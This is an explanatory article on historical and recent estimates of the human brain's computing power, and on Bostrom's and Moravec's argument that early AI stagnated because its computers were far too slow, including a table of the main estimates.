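# Estimates of the Brain's Computing Power and Whether Early AI Failed for Lack of Hardware

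## The argument and the terms it uses

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that artificial intelligence (AI) stagnated in the 1970s and 1980s because its computers were far too slow. Researchers at the time used machines that did about 10^6 (one million) operations per second, where an operation is one elementary step, such as an addition. Bostrom estimated that human-level performance takes between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second. The machines were therefore at least a hundred million times too slow, and perhaps a hundred billion. Bostrom concluded that the AI project of those years "couldn't possibly have succeeded".

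The argument goes back to Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Stanford in the 1970s and later at Carnegie Mellon. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the computers of the day were less powerful than nervous systems by a factor of about a million, and gave this as a reason for the field's disappointing progress. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) put the gap at a factor of a hundred million. The argument still has supporters. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes an essay by the researcher Samuel Albanie, who spent months at Oxford designing clever program structures by hand. In 2021 a simple system trained with far more computation beat them, and Albanie then found the same lesson in Moravec's 1976 essay.

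Moravec and Bostrom were both responding to pessimism based on AI's record. Half a century of work had produced little, and Moravec reported that many long-time researchers therefore expected intelligent machines to take centuries. But if computers were so slow that the work was bound to fail, its failure doesn't support that forecast.

### The AI winters

The stagnation overlaps with the "AI winters", periods when funding for AI and interest in it fell. The phrase, an allusion to nuclear winter, comes from a 1984 conference panel where Drew McDermott of Yale warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster. Popular accounts place a first winter between 1974 and 1980. They blame a hostile 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill for Britain's Science Research Council. In the same year, the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency, later DARPA, from funding work without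 direct military relevance. Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* disputes that story with membership figures. The main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, so the cuts probably hurt only a few famous laboratories. Nobody seriously disputes the winter of the late 1980s. As Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* recounts, companies had bought expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists, then found they had to hire new specialists to maintain them. DARPA had started a large programme in 1983 on the assumption that existing methods would be ready for wide use once hardware improved. It dropped the programme's flagship, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987. That disappointment is a poor test of Bostrom's argument, because even the supercomputers of 1990 did only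 about 10^9 calculations per second.

### The argument in steps

Bostrom's reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain performs about N operations per second, with N somewhere around 10^14 to 10^17.
2. A machine needs roughly N operations per second to match human intellectual performance.
3. AI researchers of the 1960s to 1980s had a tiny fraction of N.
4. So their failures are no evidence about how AI would fare on adequate machines.

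The move to the conclusion is a point about evidence. Suppose the methods of the 1970s were sound. On machines that slow they would have failed anyway. Suppose they were worthless, and they would have failed too. In the language of probability, the ratio

P(failure | sound methods, slow machines) / P(failure | unsound methods, slow machines)

is close to 1, and an observation with a ratio of 1 should not move anyone's opinion of the methods. The reasoning does not rescue those methods, which may have been bad as well as starved of computing power. Nor does it excuse every failure. A program that failed at a task well within the reach of a 10^6-operation machine failed for some other reason.

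Bostrom also made a stronger claim, that the computers of the seventies had roughly the power of an insect's nervous system and "achieved approximately insect-level intelligence". Moravec likewise held that AI performance tends to rise as fast as the hardware available to researchers improves. This view explains early failures and also predicts that AI should improve as machines do. The insect comparison is loose, because some early programs did things no insect can. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to score positions and beat a Connecticut champion, running on an IBM computer that Moravec rated at a fraction of a million instructions per second.

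Premise 1 depends on neuroscience. The brain's nerve cells, or neurons, signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes, which pass from cell to cell at connections called synapses. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, gives rough totals of 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and thinks each neuron fires only 0.1 to 1 times a second on average. Researchers convert such figures into operations per second in different ways. Bostrom's 10^17 comes from counting signals at synapses, while Moravec's 10^14 is scaled up from the retina. Other published figures vary much more widely. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists one below 10^15 and others, for emulating a brain in fine detail, as high as 10^25. This spread matters less than one might expect for the argument about the past, because even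 the bottom of Carlsmith's favoured range, 10^13, is ten million times what Bostrom thinks the early researchers had.

Premise 2 is easier to challenge. If a brain does its work with N operations per second, then N is enough, but a well-designed program might need far fewer. Carlsmith estimates only how much computing would suffice and leaves the minimum open. Programs that already match people at some task provide the best check, since engineers can measure how much computing the programs use and can sometimes run them on old machines.

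Laboratory records and budgets can largely settle premise 3. Moravec claimed that the power available to AI programs stayed near one million instructions per second between 1960 and 1990, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whether the relevant machine was the typical researcher's or the largest that any AI researcher could use. Moravec replied that a few exceptional areas did get supercomputers. Computer chess was the best known, and such exceptions are useful because they show what AI researchers of the period could do with more power.

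The histories of individual projects bear on the conclusion, as does what happened after faster machines arrived. Bostrom added postscripts to the 1998 paper during that period. By October 2005, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which exceeded the lower brain estimate, but Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. He still saw none in March 2008. The paper had allowed for up to a decade between the first such supercomputer and AI researchers being able to experiment on one, so the lack of a breakthrough did not refute it. It does rule out the naive reading that brain-sized hardware brings brain-like ability with it.

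### What the units measure

Moravec measured computer speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, the usual unit before the 1990s. His "1 MIPS" and Bostrom's 10^6 operations per second therefore describe the same machines. Recent writers prefer FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers stored in a form like scientific notation.

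There is no fixed conversion rate between the units. An instruction may multiply two numbers, but it may also fetch one from memory or jump to another part of the program. A machine without circuits for floating-point arithmetic needs many instructions for a single FLOP, while a modern processor can do several FLOPs in one instruction. A MIPS rating may not even match the number of instructions a machine executes per second. The VAX-11/780, a minicomputer common in AI laboratories of the early 1980s, was rated at one MIPS because it kept pace with an IBM model of that rating, but according to a page at Edinboro University it executed only about 500,000 instructions per second. Engineers then rated other machines as multiples of the VAX. In Netlib's *PDS*, a database of computer performance, one MIPS means the VAX's score of 1,757 on a test program called Dhrystone, whose author warns there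 against trusting ratings from its older version.

Anders Sandberg raised the problem in the same peer commentary, arguing that a MIPS figure depends heavily on the test and on the design of the processor. Moravec answered that the standard tests usually agreed to within a factor of two. That may be right for computers, but brains are harder to compare because estimates of their computing power count different things. Bostrom treated each bit of signal crossing a synapse as one operation, whereas Moravec counted the instructions a robot-vision program would need to do the retina's job. Neither method includes the work of moving information from place to place. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that work at 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit computer scientists use to measure communication.

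If the gap is a factor of a hundred million, a hundredfold error in the estimate still leaves a gap of at least a million. But the error matters a good deal for predicting when hardware will match the brain, because if computing power doubles every eighteen months, a factor of 100 shifts the date by about ten years.

Hardware must provide enough memory as well as enough speed. Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes in total. A medium-sized computer of 1980 had about one megabyte, so the shortfall in memory was about as large as the shortfall in speed.

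### Running a program and finding one

N is a finished program's running compute, the rate at which it does calculations. Producing a program that learns from data also takes a separate and often enormous amount of calculation, called training compute, which researchers measure as a total in FLOP. Training a system means running it many times. Carlsmith's example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained on about five million games of Go. Moravec expected robot makers to separate training from running in the same way. Factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as any that could fit in a robot, would do the learning, and the makers would then copy the results into robots with modest processors.

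"The computers were too slow" can therefore mean two things. The running claim is that no program could have shown human-level ability on the machines of the time. The development claim is that the machines were too slow for researchers to find, train and test the methods that work. Bostrom's "couldn't possibly" expresses the running claim. Moravec's 1976 essay relies more on the development claim. Moravec wrote that faster machines would let researchers try competing schemes that were then impractical, and that the results would suggest improvements. Slow machines also used up programmers' time, because a program in interpreted Lisp, a language in which AI researchers could write quickly, needed 10 to 100 times as much computing as one written by hand in machine code.

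Either claim can be true without the other. A program might converse as well as a person using only 10^6 operations per second, but need a training run of 10^18 operations to find its settings. A 1970s computer that performed 10^6 operations per second could run this program, but would take 10^12 seconds, about 32,000 years, to train it. If such a program exists, the running claim is false, and if no other route to human-level ability takes less computation, the development claim is true. Alternatively, even the program that needs the fewest operations might need 10^14 for each second of thought, but its designers might be able to work out the method on paper and check it on small puzzles. They could have had everything ready in 1975 except a fast enough machine, since the same computer would have taken a little over three years to produce one second of thought. In that case, the running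 claim is true and the development claim is false.

John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, was one prominent critic who separated the two claims in this way. He wrote in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, though the shortest path to it might include the million-fold speed-up.

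N bears directly on the running claim but only indirectly on the development claim, which depends on the computing that researchers need for all their training runs and failed experiments. Carlsmith notes that the computing needed to train a system depends partly on the computing needed to run it, so N is still informative there, but it is only part of the calculation. The conclusion is also weaker if only the development claim holds. Failure was then likely rather than certain, because a lucky or exceptionally able researcher might still have found the right program, so decades without such a program are slight evidence that the search was going badly.

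Two rival explanations attribute the failure to something other than hardware. The first, missing theory, is that nobody knew a method that would have worked at any speed. The second, missing knowledge or data, is that programs lacked either the facts about the world that people take for granted or examples to learn from. Hanson raised the point about knowledge against Moravec. Performance had tracked machine speed in chess, image analysis and speech recognition, he argued, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields precisely because they thought speed was the limit there, and had chosen problems where the limit was how much the program knew. Doug Lenat, who set out in the 1980s to enter common sense into a computer by hand, estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth of it would take about 2,000 person-years of work, which a faster processor would not have reduced.

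These rival explanations are compatible with the running claim, since a field can lack both a fast enough machine and a good idea. They are harder to separate from the development claim. If researchers find methods by trying things out, and slow machines allow few trials, then the theory was missing partly because the machines were slow. The use of data also depends on hardware, because a program that learns from more examples needs more computing to process them. To distinguish the explanations, we can ask whether people could have reached the missing idea on paper or on a small machine, and whether an old program improves when it runs on a fast one.

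Moravec thought AI needed more than fast computers. In reply to Hanson, he described a simple model in which 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations achieve human-level AI in year 20, when their machines reach 10^8 MIPS. If all but ten are dismissed and the savings are spent on supercomputers, the remaining ten have that much computing power by year 14. Moravec doubted that they would succeed by then, because ten people could not get through enough trial and error.

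## Estimates from counting neurons and synapses

The first premise of Bostrom's argument needs a value for N, the brain's operations per second. Most published values come from a single multiplication:

N = neurons × synapses per neuron × signals per second × operations per signal

The first two factors, multiplied together, give the number of synapses in the brain. The third is the average rate at which spikes arrive at each synapse, and the last is the amount of computation a program would need to reproduce the effect of one arriving spike. The result is a mechanistic estimate, which adds up the computation needed to reproduce each part of the brain's machinery, regardless of the part's purpose.

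*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) collects nine estimates of this form. They range from about 10^12 to 10^17, mainly because they use different synapse counts and firing rates. All nine rely on nearly the same reasoning, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the multiplication is the wrong approach, all of them are unreliable.

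### One formula, different inputs

The earliest counts left out synapses. In 1958 the mathematician John von Neumann assumed 10^10 nerve cells, each registering 14 distinct impressions per second. He counted each impression as one bit, which gives a total of 1.4 × 10^11 bits per second.

Moravec made a similar estimate in 1976. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each of which is either firing or not and can change state once per millisecond. These assumptions give 40 billion binary choices a thousand times a second, or 4 × 10^13 bits per second. He then measured the KA-10, the processor of his laboratory's PDP-10 mainframe, in the same unit. Each instruction selected one of 32 operations, one of 16 registers and one of about 262,000 memory locations, which amounts to 27 bits, and the machine executed about a million instructions per second. Many sequences of instructions differ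 only in order and have the same outcome, so Moravec subtracted these duplicates and arrived at 8.5 million bits per second. His figure for the brain was between four and five million times as high, a ratio he rounded to a million.

Moravec's comparison is uneven because, as he pointed out himself, he counted switches in the brain but instructions in the computer. He calculated that if engineers could rewire the KA-10 for each new task, its 100,000 components, each switching in 100 nanoseconds, would yield 10^12 bits per second. By that measure, the brain was only about 40 times ahead. Moravec defended the comparison by arguing that evolution had wired neurons efficiently for their work, while a general-purpose computer sacrifices much of its efficiency to be general. He may well have been right, but that assumption accounts for a factor of about 100,000 in the estimated gap between brain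 and computer, and counting neurons cannot test it.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that this early count gave roughly 10^12 operations per second, a fortieth of the figure in the 1976 text. The most likely explanation is a change of unit. The 2004 account mentions a plan to link a million single-chip computers to reach 10^12 instructions per second, or a million instructions per second each.

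Later estimates included synapses. In 1989 the computer scientist Ralph Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses per second and got 10^16 synapse operations per second. He also made an estimate without counting spikes, using the energy it takes to send a spike a given distance and the number of synapses along that distance, and got about 2 × 10^15. Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which Bostrom gives as 10^17.

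In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, based on 10^14 connections each working 200 times a second. In 2005 he kept nearly the same count of signals but assumed 1,000 calculations for each, to account for how a neuron's inputs interact before they reach the cell body. This raised his estimate to about 10^19 calculations per second. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), Kurzweil still thought 10^16 was enough to match what the brain's regions do.

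In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections per neuron and one spike per second, and got 10^15 FLOP/s. His estimate is 250 times smaller than Bostrom's, even though he assumed twice as many synapses. Most of the difference comes from the signal rate, which Bostrom assumed to be 100 times higher. Bostrom also counted five operations per signal instead of one.

The firing rate is also the input we can best correct with evidence. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but spikes use energy and the brain has a limited supply. In 2003 the neuroscientist Peter Lennie used the energy that spikes consume to estimate an average of 0.16 spikes per second in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Electrode recordings give higher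 rates because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent.

If Lennie is right, the rates of 100 and 200 in Bostrom's and Kurzweil's calculations are too high by a factor of 100 or more. At one spike per second, Bostrom's other inputs give 2.5 × 10^15. Bostrom partly concedes the point in a note, where he writes that finer timing inside neurons might justify multiplying his estimate by ten, but he doesn't change it because the other inputs are probably too high already.

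### Carlsmith's range

Carlsmith starts from a principle about what a model can leave out. Events inside a cell affect behaviour only if they change the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces every cell's signalling can therefore ignore the rest of its chemistry. The cost of such a model has three parts:

total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

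Standard signalling covers two events: a spike has its effect at a synapse, and the receiving neuron fires or does not.

Carlsmith multiplies 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. At the low end he allows one FLOP for each, because a spike raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, and a program can reproduce that with one addition. The addition doesn't need great precision, since estimates put the information in a synapse's strength at a few bits, and he guesses that eight-bit numbers would be enough. At the high end he allows 100 FLOP, which covers the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate of 40 and leaves some margin for the unknown. Sarpeshkar wanted to include the way a spike's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The total for synapses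 is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Since a neuron has thousands of synapses, one might expect its firing decisions to add almost nothing. They turn out to cost about as much, because simulations usually update every neuron at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. The cost then depends on the model of the neuron:

- The simplest rule in artificial networks passes on a positive total and replaces a negative one with zero. At one FLOP per step and 100 steps per second, 10^11 neurons need 10^13 FLOP/s.
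- A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith considers Hodgkin–Huxley more than the job requires, and suspects that many computational neuroscientists who hold a view on the matter would agree.

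Learning alters the strength of synapses and, more slowly, the wiring. Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike for it. The slow changes should take little computation, because adult mice lost and regrew only 3 to 5 per cent of their dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths where many synapses sit, over two weeks. For the fast changes, the usual training method for artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run them, but nobody knows what method the brain uses. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms through the cell membrane. There are far more of these than synapses, so learning could take much more computation.

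Carlsmith adds nothing to his estimate for the brain's other kinds of signalling, which use chemicals that drift between cells, glia (cells that are not neurons), direct electrical junctions and weak electric fields. He accepts that some of these affect behaviour, but most are slower, less precisely aimed or rarer than spikes. It may take about 400 spikes to release one packet of a neuropeptide, a type of molecule that carries messages to whole groups of cells. There are about as many glia as neurons, but on one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only 3 per cent of a neuron's energy. Electrical junctions are harder to dismiss because they pass signals continuously, so a simulation might have to update them every millisecond. They would then need more computation in total than ordinary synapses unless they are about a thousand times rarer.

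The total estimate remains 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He is a philosopher by training and formed these judgements after consulting more than 30 experts. The similar ranges for the different parts don't independently support each other, because he began with one FLOP per spike and added a margin.

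Carlsmith's estimate depends heavily on counting computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond, at one FLOP per update, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for the same brain. Simulators can avoid this extra computation. In 2009, a team that included IBM's Dharmendra Modha did so by updating neurons at every step but synapses only when they received a spike.

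### Arguments for a much higher figure

The greatest uncertainty about when a neuron fires concerns its dendrites, the branches on which it receives most of its signals. Simple models treat dendrites as wires leading to the cell body, but real dendrites do some processing of their own. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) describes branches that respond to either of two inputs but not to both. A single input opens channels that set off a local spike, while simultaneous inputs push the voltage so high that the channels shut down. A single unit of the simplest artificial networks cannot make this distinction, so it is too simple as a model of a neuron. But two or three such units together can, so this discovery alone adds little to N.

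Beniaguev and colleagues tried in 2020 to measure the complexity of a whole neuron. They took a detailed simulation of one kind of cortical cell, gave it random inputs, and trained artificial networks to predict its voltage and its spikes to the millisecond. Only a large network, with seven layers of 128 channels each, succeeded. When they removed the effect of NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith calculated that the large network does about 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, per simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range.

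This is the best evidence for a very high N, but the total is doubtful for several reasons. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network could make the same predictions. Their network imitated a simulation rather than a living cell, and it predicted the exact voltage, which may not matter to the rest of the brain. The computing power needed to predict a system also doesn't measure what the system can do. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict but cannot do a supercomputer's work. Earlier attempts also used far smaller networks. In 2003 Poirazi and colleagues used a two-layer network to account for 94 per cent of the variation in a detailed model of a similar cell.

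Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which was to teach a living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, as a network of that size can. If the neuron learned, the case for a high N would become very strong. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on Carlsmith's project, was very sceptical that it would. Recent papers repeat the 2020 finding without settling the matter. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) cites five hidden layers for the network, while the 2025 paper on NeuroAI cites five to eight.

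Dario Amodei, another of the project's advisers, offered a general reason to expect dendrites to add little computation. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, a model without dendrites does 1,000 additions and then one non-linear step, such as a threshold. If that step takes 10 FLOP, the total is 1,010 FLOP. Dividing the inputs among 10 branches, each with its own non-linear step, raises the total only to 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, they cannot have more of these steps than inputs, so the total can grow at most about elevenfold.

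This argument is weak because, as Carlsmith recognises, it counts computation for every input at every time step. His own estimate counts computation only for spikes. A thousand synapses that each receive one spike per second need about one FLOP per millisecond, while 100 branches that must be updated every millisecond would need 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond. For 10^11 neurons, that is 10^17 FLOP/s, or 10^18 with ten times as many branches. Dendrites could therefore raise N to the top of Carlsmith's range or somewhat beyond, but on this reasoning N would still be well below 10^21.

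Some still higher figures answer a different question. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, define an emulation as a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. Matching its outputs is not enough. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the cost of emulation at many levels, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations to 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. AI Impacts lists the three levels that participants at their workshop found most plausible:

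- 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons
- 10^22 FLOP/s for electrophysiology, the detailed electrical behaviour of the cells
- 10^25 FLOP/s for the metabolome, which adds the cells' chemistry

These numbers are rough even compared with other estimates of the brain's computing power. Carlsmith could not reconcile the 10^18 with the method behind the other entries, which seems to give 10^19. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that running biophysically detailed models of a whole human brain in real time would need exascale computers, which do 10^18 operations per second or more. That threshold is far lower than 10^22, although the two estimates may assume different levels of detail. Bostrom's second premise is about matching what people can do, so the computing power needed to simulate a cell's chemistry matters to it only if thinking depends on that chemistry in ways that no simpler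 model can capture.

### Arguments for a lower figure

A lower estimate of the brain's computing power would weaken the argument that early AI failed for lack of hardware, while a higher one would only widen the gap between the brain and the machines of the 1970s. Bostrom held that the true value could not be much above 10^17 operations per second but might be far lower, because the brain appears to be highly redundant. Single neurons are noisy, so large groups often have to fire together before a signal stands out. Digital components are reliable, so a program might replace the whole group with something much simpler. Bostrom suggested that replacing modules of 1,000 neurons at a time might reduce the requirement to 1,000 operations per neuron per second, or 10^14 in all, the same as Moravec's retina-based figure.

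One objection to this, in Moravec's 1976 essay, is that evolution should have got rid of spare neurons because they use energy. But the brain needs the neurons that drown out noise, even though a computer without that noise could do without them.

Recordings of brain activity give the idea some support. In 2017 Wärnberg and Kumar wrote that about ten variables are enough to describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. A program that had to track only those ten might need at least a hundred times less computation. Carlsmith would have put this possibility first on his list for further work. But the activity may look simple because laboratory animals mostly perform very simple tasks.

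A count of parts can also be badly wrong when nobody understands how the parts work together. Carlsmith tried the method on the V100, a graphics processor with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. One FLOP per transistor per tick would be 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the chip performs about 10^14. The count is too high by a factor of 200,000, close to the factor that separated the KA-10's switching from its programmed power in Moravec's calculation. Neurons are not transistors, and a count of neurons could just as well miss something essential and be too low. But if the same error applied to an estimate of 10^15, N would be near 10^10, and a computer of one million operations per second would be about ten thousand times too slow instead of a billion times. Von Neumann's count, the lowest of those above, leaves a similar gap, since it is about 16,000 times what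 Moravec's measure gives for the KA-10.

### Recent estimates and brain-sized simulations

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not narrowed the range or clearly moved it. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain at 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP/s, mostly above Carlsmith's range. It multiplies 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per neuron by a firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 per second, the fastest a neuron could fire given the brief pause it needs after each spike. With average firing rates of 0.1 to 1 per second, the same inputs give roughly 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s, so the higher estimate mostly reflects the old disagreement about firing rates.

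Other recent papers rely on earlier estimates. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16, based on published estimates that it says range from 10^15 to 10^17, and attributes the range to differences in what each author counts. Counting only spikes crossing synapses gives the low end, and including processing in dendrites and slower chemical signals raises the total.

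Researchers have run simulations with as many neurons as a human brain. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, which ran in one-millisecond steps on a cluster with a theoretical peak of 1.26 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This does not confirm the upper end of Carlsmith's range, because the peak is the cluster's maximum speed rather than the computation the simulation used. The network also had only about 550 synapses per neuron, while Carlsmith's sources give 1,000 to 10,000. More importantly, a network with as many neurons as a brain does not necessarily have a brain's abilities, and testing the estimate would require a network that does.

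Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory and the links between processors now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing speed does. A shortage of data is a more basic limit, and researchers still do not know which biological details an emulation needs. For example, the worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a map of their connections has been available since 1986. Even at Beniaguev's 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, simulating all of them would take about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a small fraction of one V100's capacity. Yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. By 2025, models could reproduce specific behaviours. For this animal, at least, computers have been fast enough for years, but researchers do not know enough about how its cells work.

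The table sets out the main estimates with their inputs. Rates are per second, and each result keeps its author's unit.

| Author | Year | Neurons or synapses | Signals or steps per second | Cost of each | Result per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann | 1958 | 10^10 neurons | 14 | 1 bit | 1.4 × 10^11 bits |
| Moravec | 1976 | 4 × 10^10 neurons | 1,000 | 1 bit | 4 × 10^13 bits |
| Merkle | 1989 | 10^15 synapses | 10 | 1 synapse operation | 10^16 synapse operations |
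| Bostrom | 1998 | 5 × 10^14 synapses | 100 | 5 bits | 2.5 × 10^17 operations, rounded to 10^17 |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | 10^14 synapses | 200 | 1 calculation | 2 × 10^16 calculations |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 10^14 synapses | about 200 | 1,000 calculations | about 10^19 calculations |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | depends on level of detail | depends on level | depends on level | 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 FLOP |
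| Tegmark | 2017 | 10^15 synapses | 1 | 1 FLOP | 10^15 FLOP |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 100 FLOP | 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP |
| Beniaguev and colleagues, scaled up by Carlsmith | 2020 | 10^11 neurons | 1,000 | 2 × 10^7 FLOP | 2 × 10^21 FLOP |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 2025 | 8.6 × 10^10 neurons | 1,000 to 2,000 | 10^3 to 10^4 FLOP | 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOP |

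## Estimates from the retina and the visual system

A functional estimate starts from a job that part of the brain does, rather than from a count of neurons and synapses. The researcher picks a piece of the brain whose job a program can already do, works out how much computing the program uses, and multiplies by the size of the brain relative to the piece:

N = program's operations per second × (size of the brain / size of the piece)

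This method is useful because its first factor comes from a working program, whereas the number of operations per signal used in synapse-based estimates is largely guesswork. Carlsmith nevertheless gives functional estimates less weight than mechanistic ones, because the program may do only part of what the tissue does, and the rest of the brain may do more or less computing for its size than that tissue.

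### Moravec's retina calculation

The retina is a paper-thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec chose it because researchers understood it unusually well and because robot-vision programs already did similar work. Of its roughly 100 million neurons, about a million are ganglion cells, whose long fibres make up the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell responds to one small patch of the image. It signals a difference in brightness across the patch, which marks an edge, or a change over time, which marks motion. The 1998 calculation has four steps:

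1. For each image, the retina makes about a million detections of edges or motion.
2. A robot-vision program takes about 100 instructions for one detection, so a whole image takes 10^8.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. The whole brain therefore comes to 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

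The first three steps give a fairly good estimate for detecting edges and motion. Barak Pearlmutter, one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, expected the robot-vision figure to be accurate. Ten images a second is roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate images, though they notice flicker up to about 50 flashes a second, and using 50 would make the estimate five times larger. Rahul Sarpeshkar, who started from the retina's synapses rather than the task it performs, assumed at least one multiplication per synapse 12 times a second and got at least 10^10 FLOP/s. He gave little justification for that assumption, but with it the two methods' estimates for the retina are within about a factor of ten of each other.

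Experience with robots suggests that 1,000 MIPS may even be too high an estimate for the retina. In Moravec's summary of thirty years of computer vision, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road, and 1,000 MIPS to build a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings. People do that last task in the brain rather than the eye, though in far more detail.

Step 4 is much less reliable. Moravec takes the retina to be less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. Sarpeshkar gives it an area of 25 square centimetres and an average thickness of 0.16 millimetres, for a volume of 0.4 cubic centimetres. With Sarpeshkar's figures, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina, and the same calculation gives 4 × 10^12 instructions per second.

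Step 3 is relevant to the argument about early AI even without step 4. A 1-MIPS computer running programs of this kind is a thousand times too slow to find edges and motion at the speed and resolution of one human eye, whatever the right multiplier is for the rest of the brain.

### How Moravec's figure changed

The argument grew out of work on computer vision. Moravec later recalled that in the early 1970s it became obvious that the laboratory's PDP-10 was far too slow for even simple stereo vision in real time. The 1976 essay drew on this experience to compare the PDP-10 with the human visual system. The unit of comparison is one simple operation on a whole image of a million points, such as subtracting the local average brightness from every point.

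Moravec took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that carries out one such step, so each image goes through a thousand steps. At ten images a second, that is 10,000 steps per second. On the PDP-10, a tightly written program took at least 10 seconds to apply one step to a picture of 256 by 256 points, and would have taken 160 seconds for a million points. So the machine was too slow by a factor of 10,000 × 160, or 1.6 million. Moravec divided this by ten, because a program need not apply every step to every part of every picture, and gave the result as 100,000 PDP-10s.

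This figure covers vision alone. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) charted human vision at roughly a tenth of the power of the whole brain. He based the whole-brain figure on his count of switching neurons.

The PDP-10 ran about a million instructions per second, so processing a million points in 160 seconds took about 160 instructions per point, close to the 100 in the 1998 calculation. The number of instructions per detection barely changed in 22 years, and the later growth in Moravec's figure came from the multiplier.

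In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the estimate for a book. He began with 10^9 operations per second for the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons, and got 10^13 for the brain. In the 1990s he kept the retina figure but scaled by volume, because neurons elsewhere in the brain tend to be much larger than retinal ones. That raised the estimate to 10^14.

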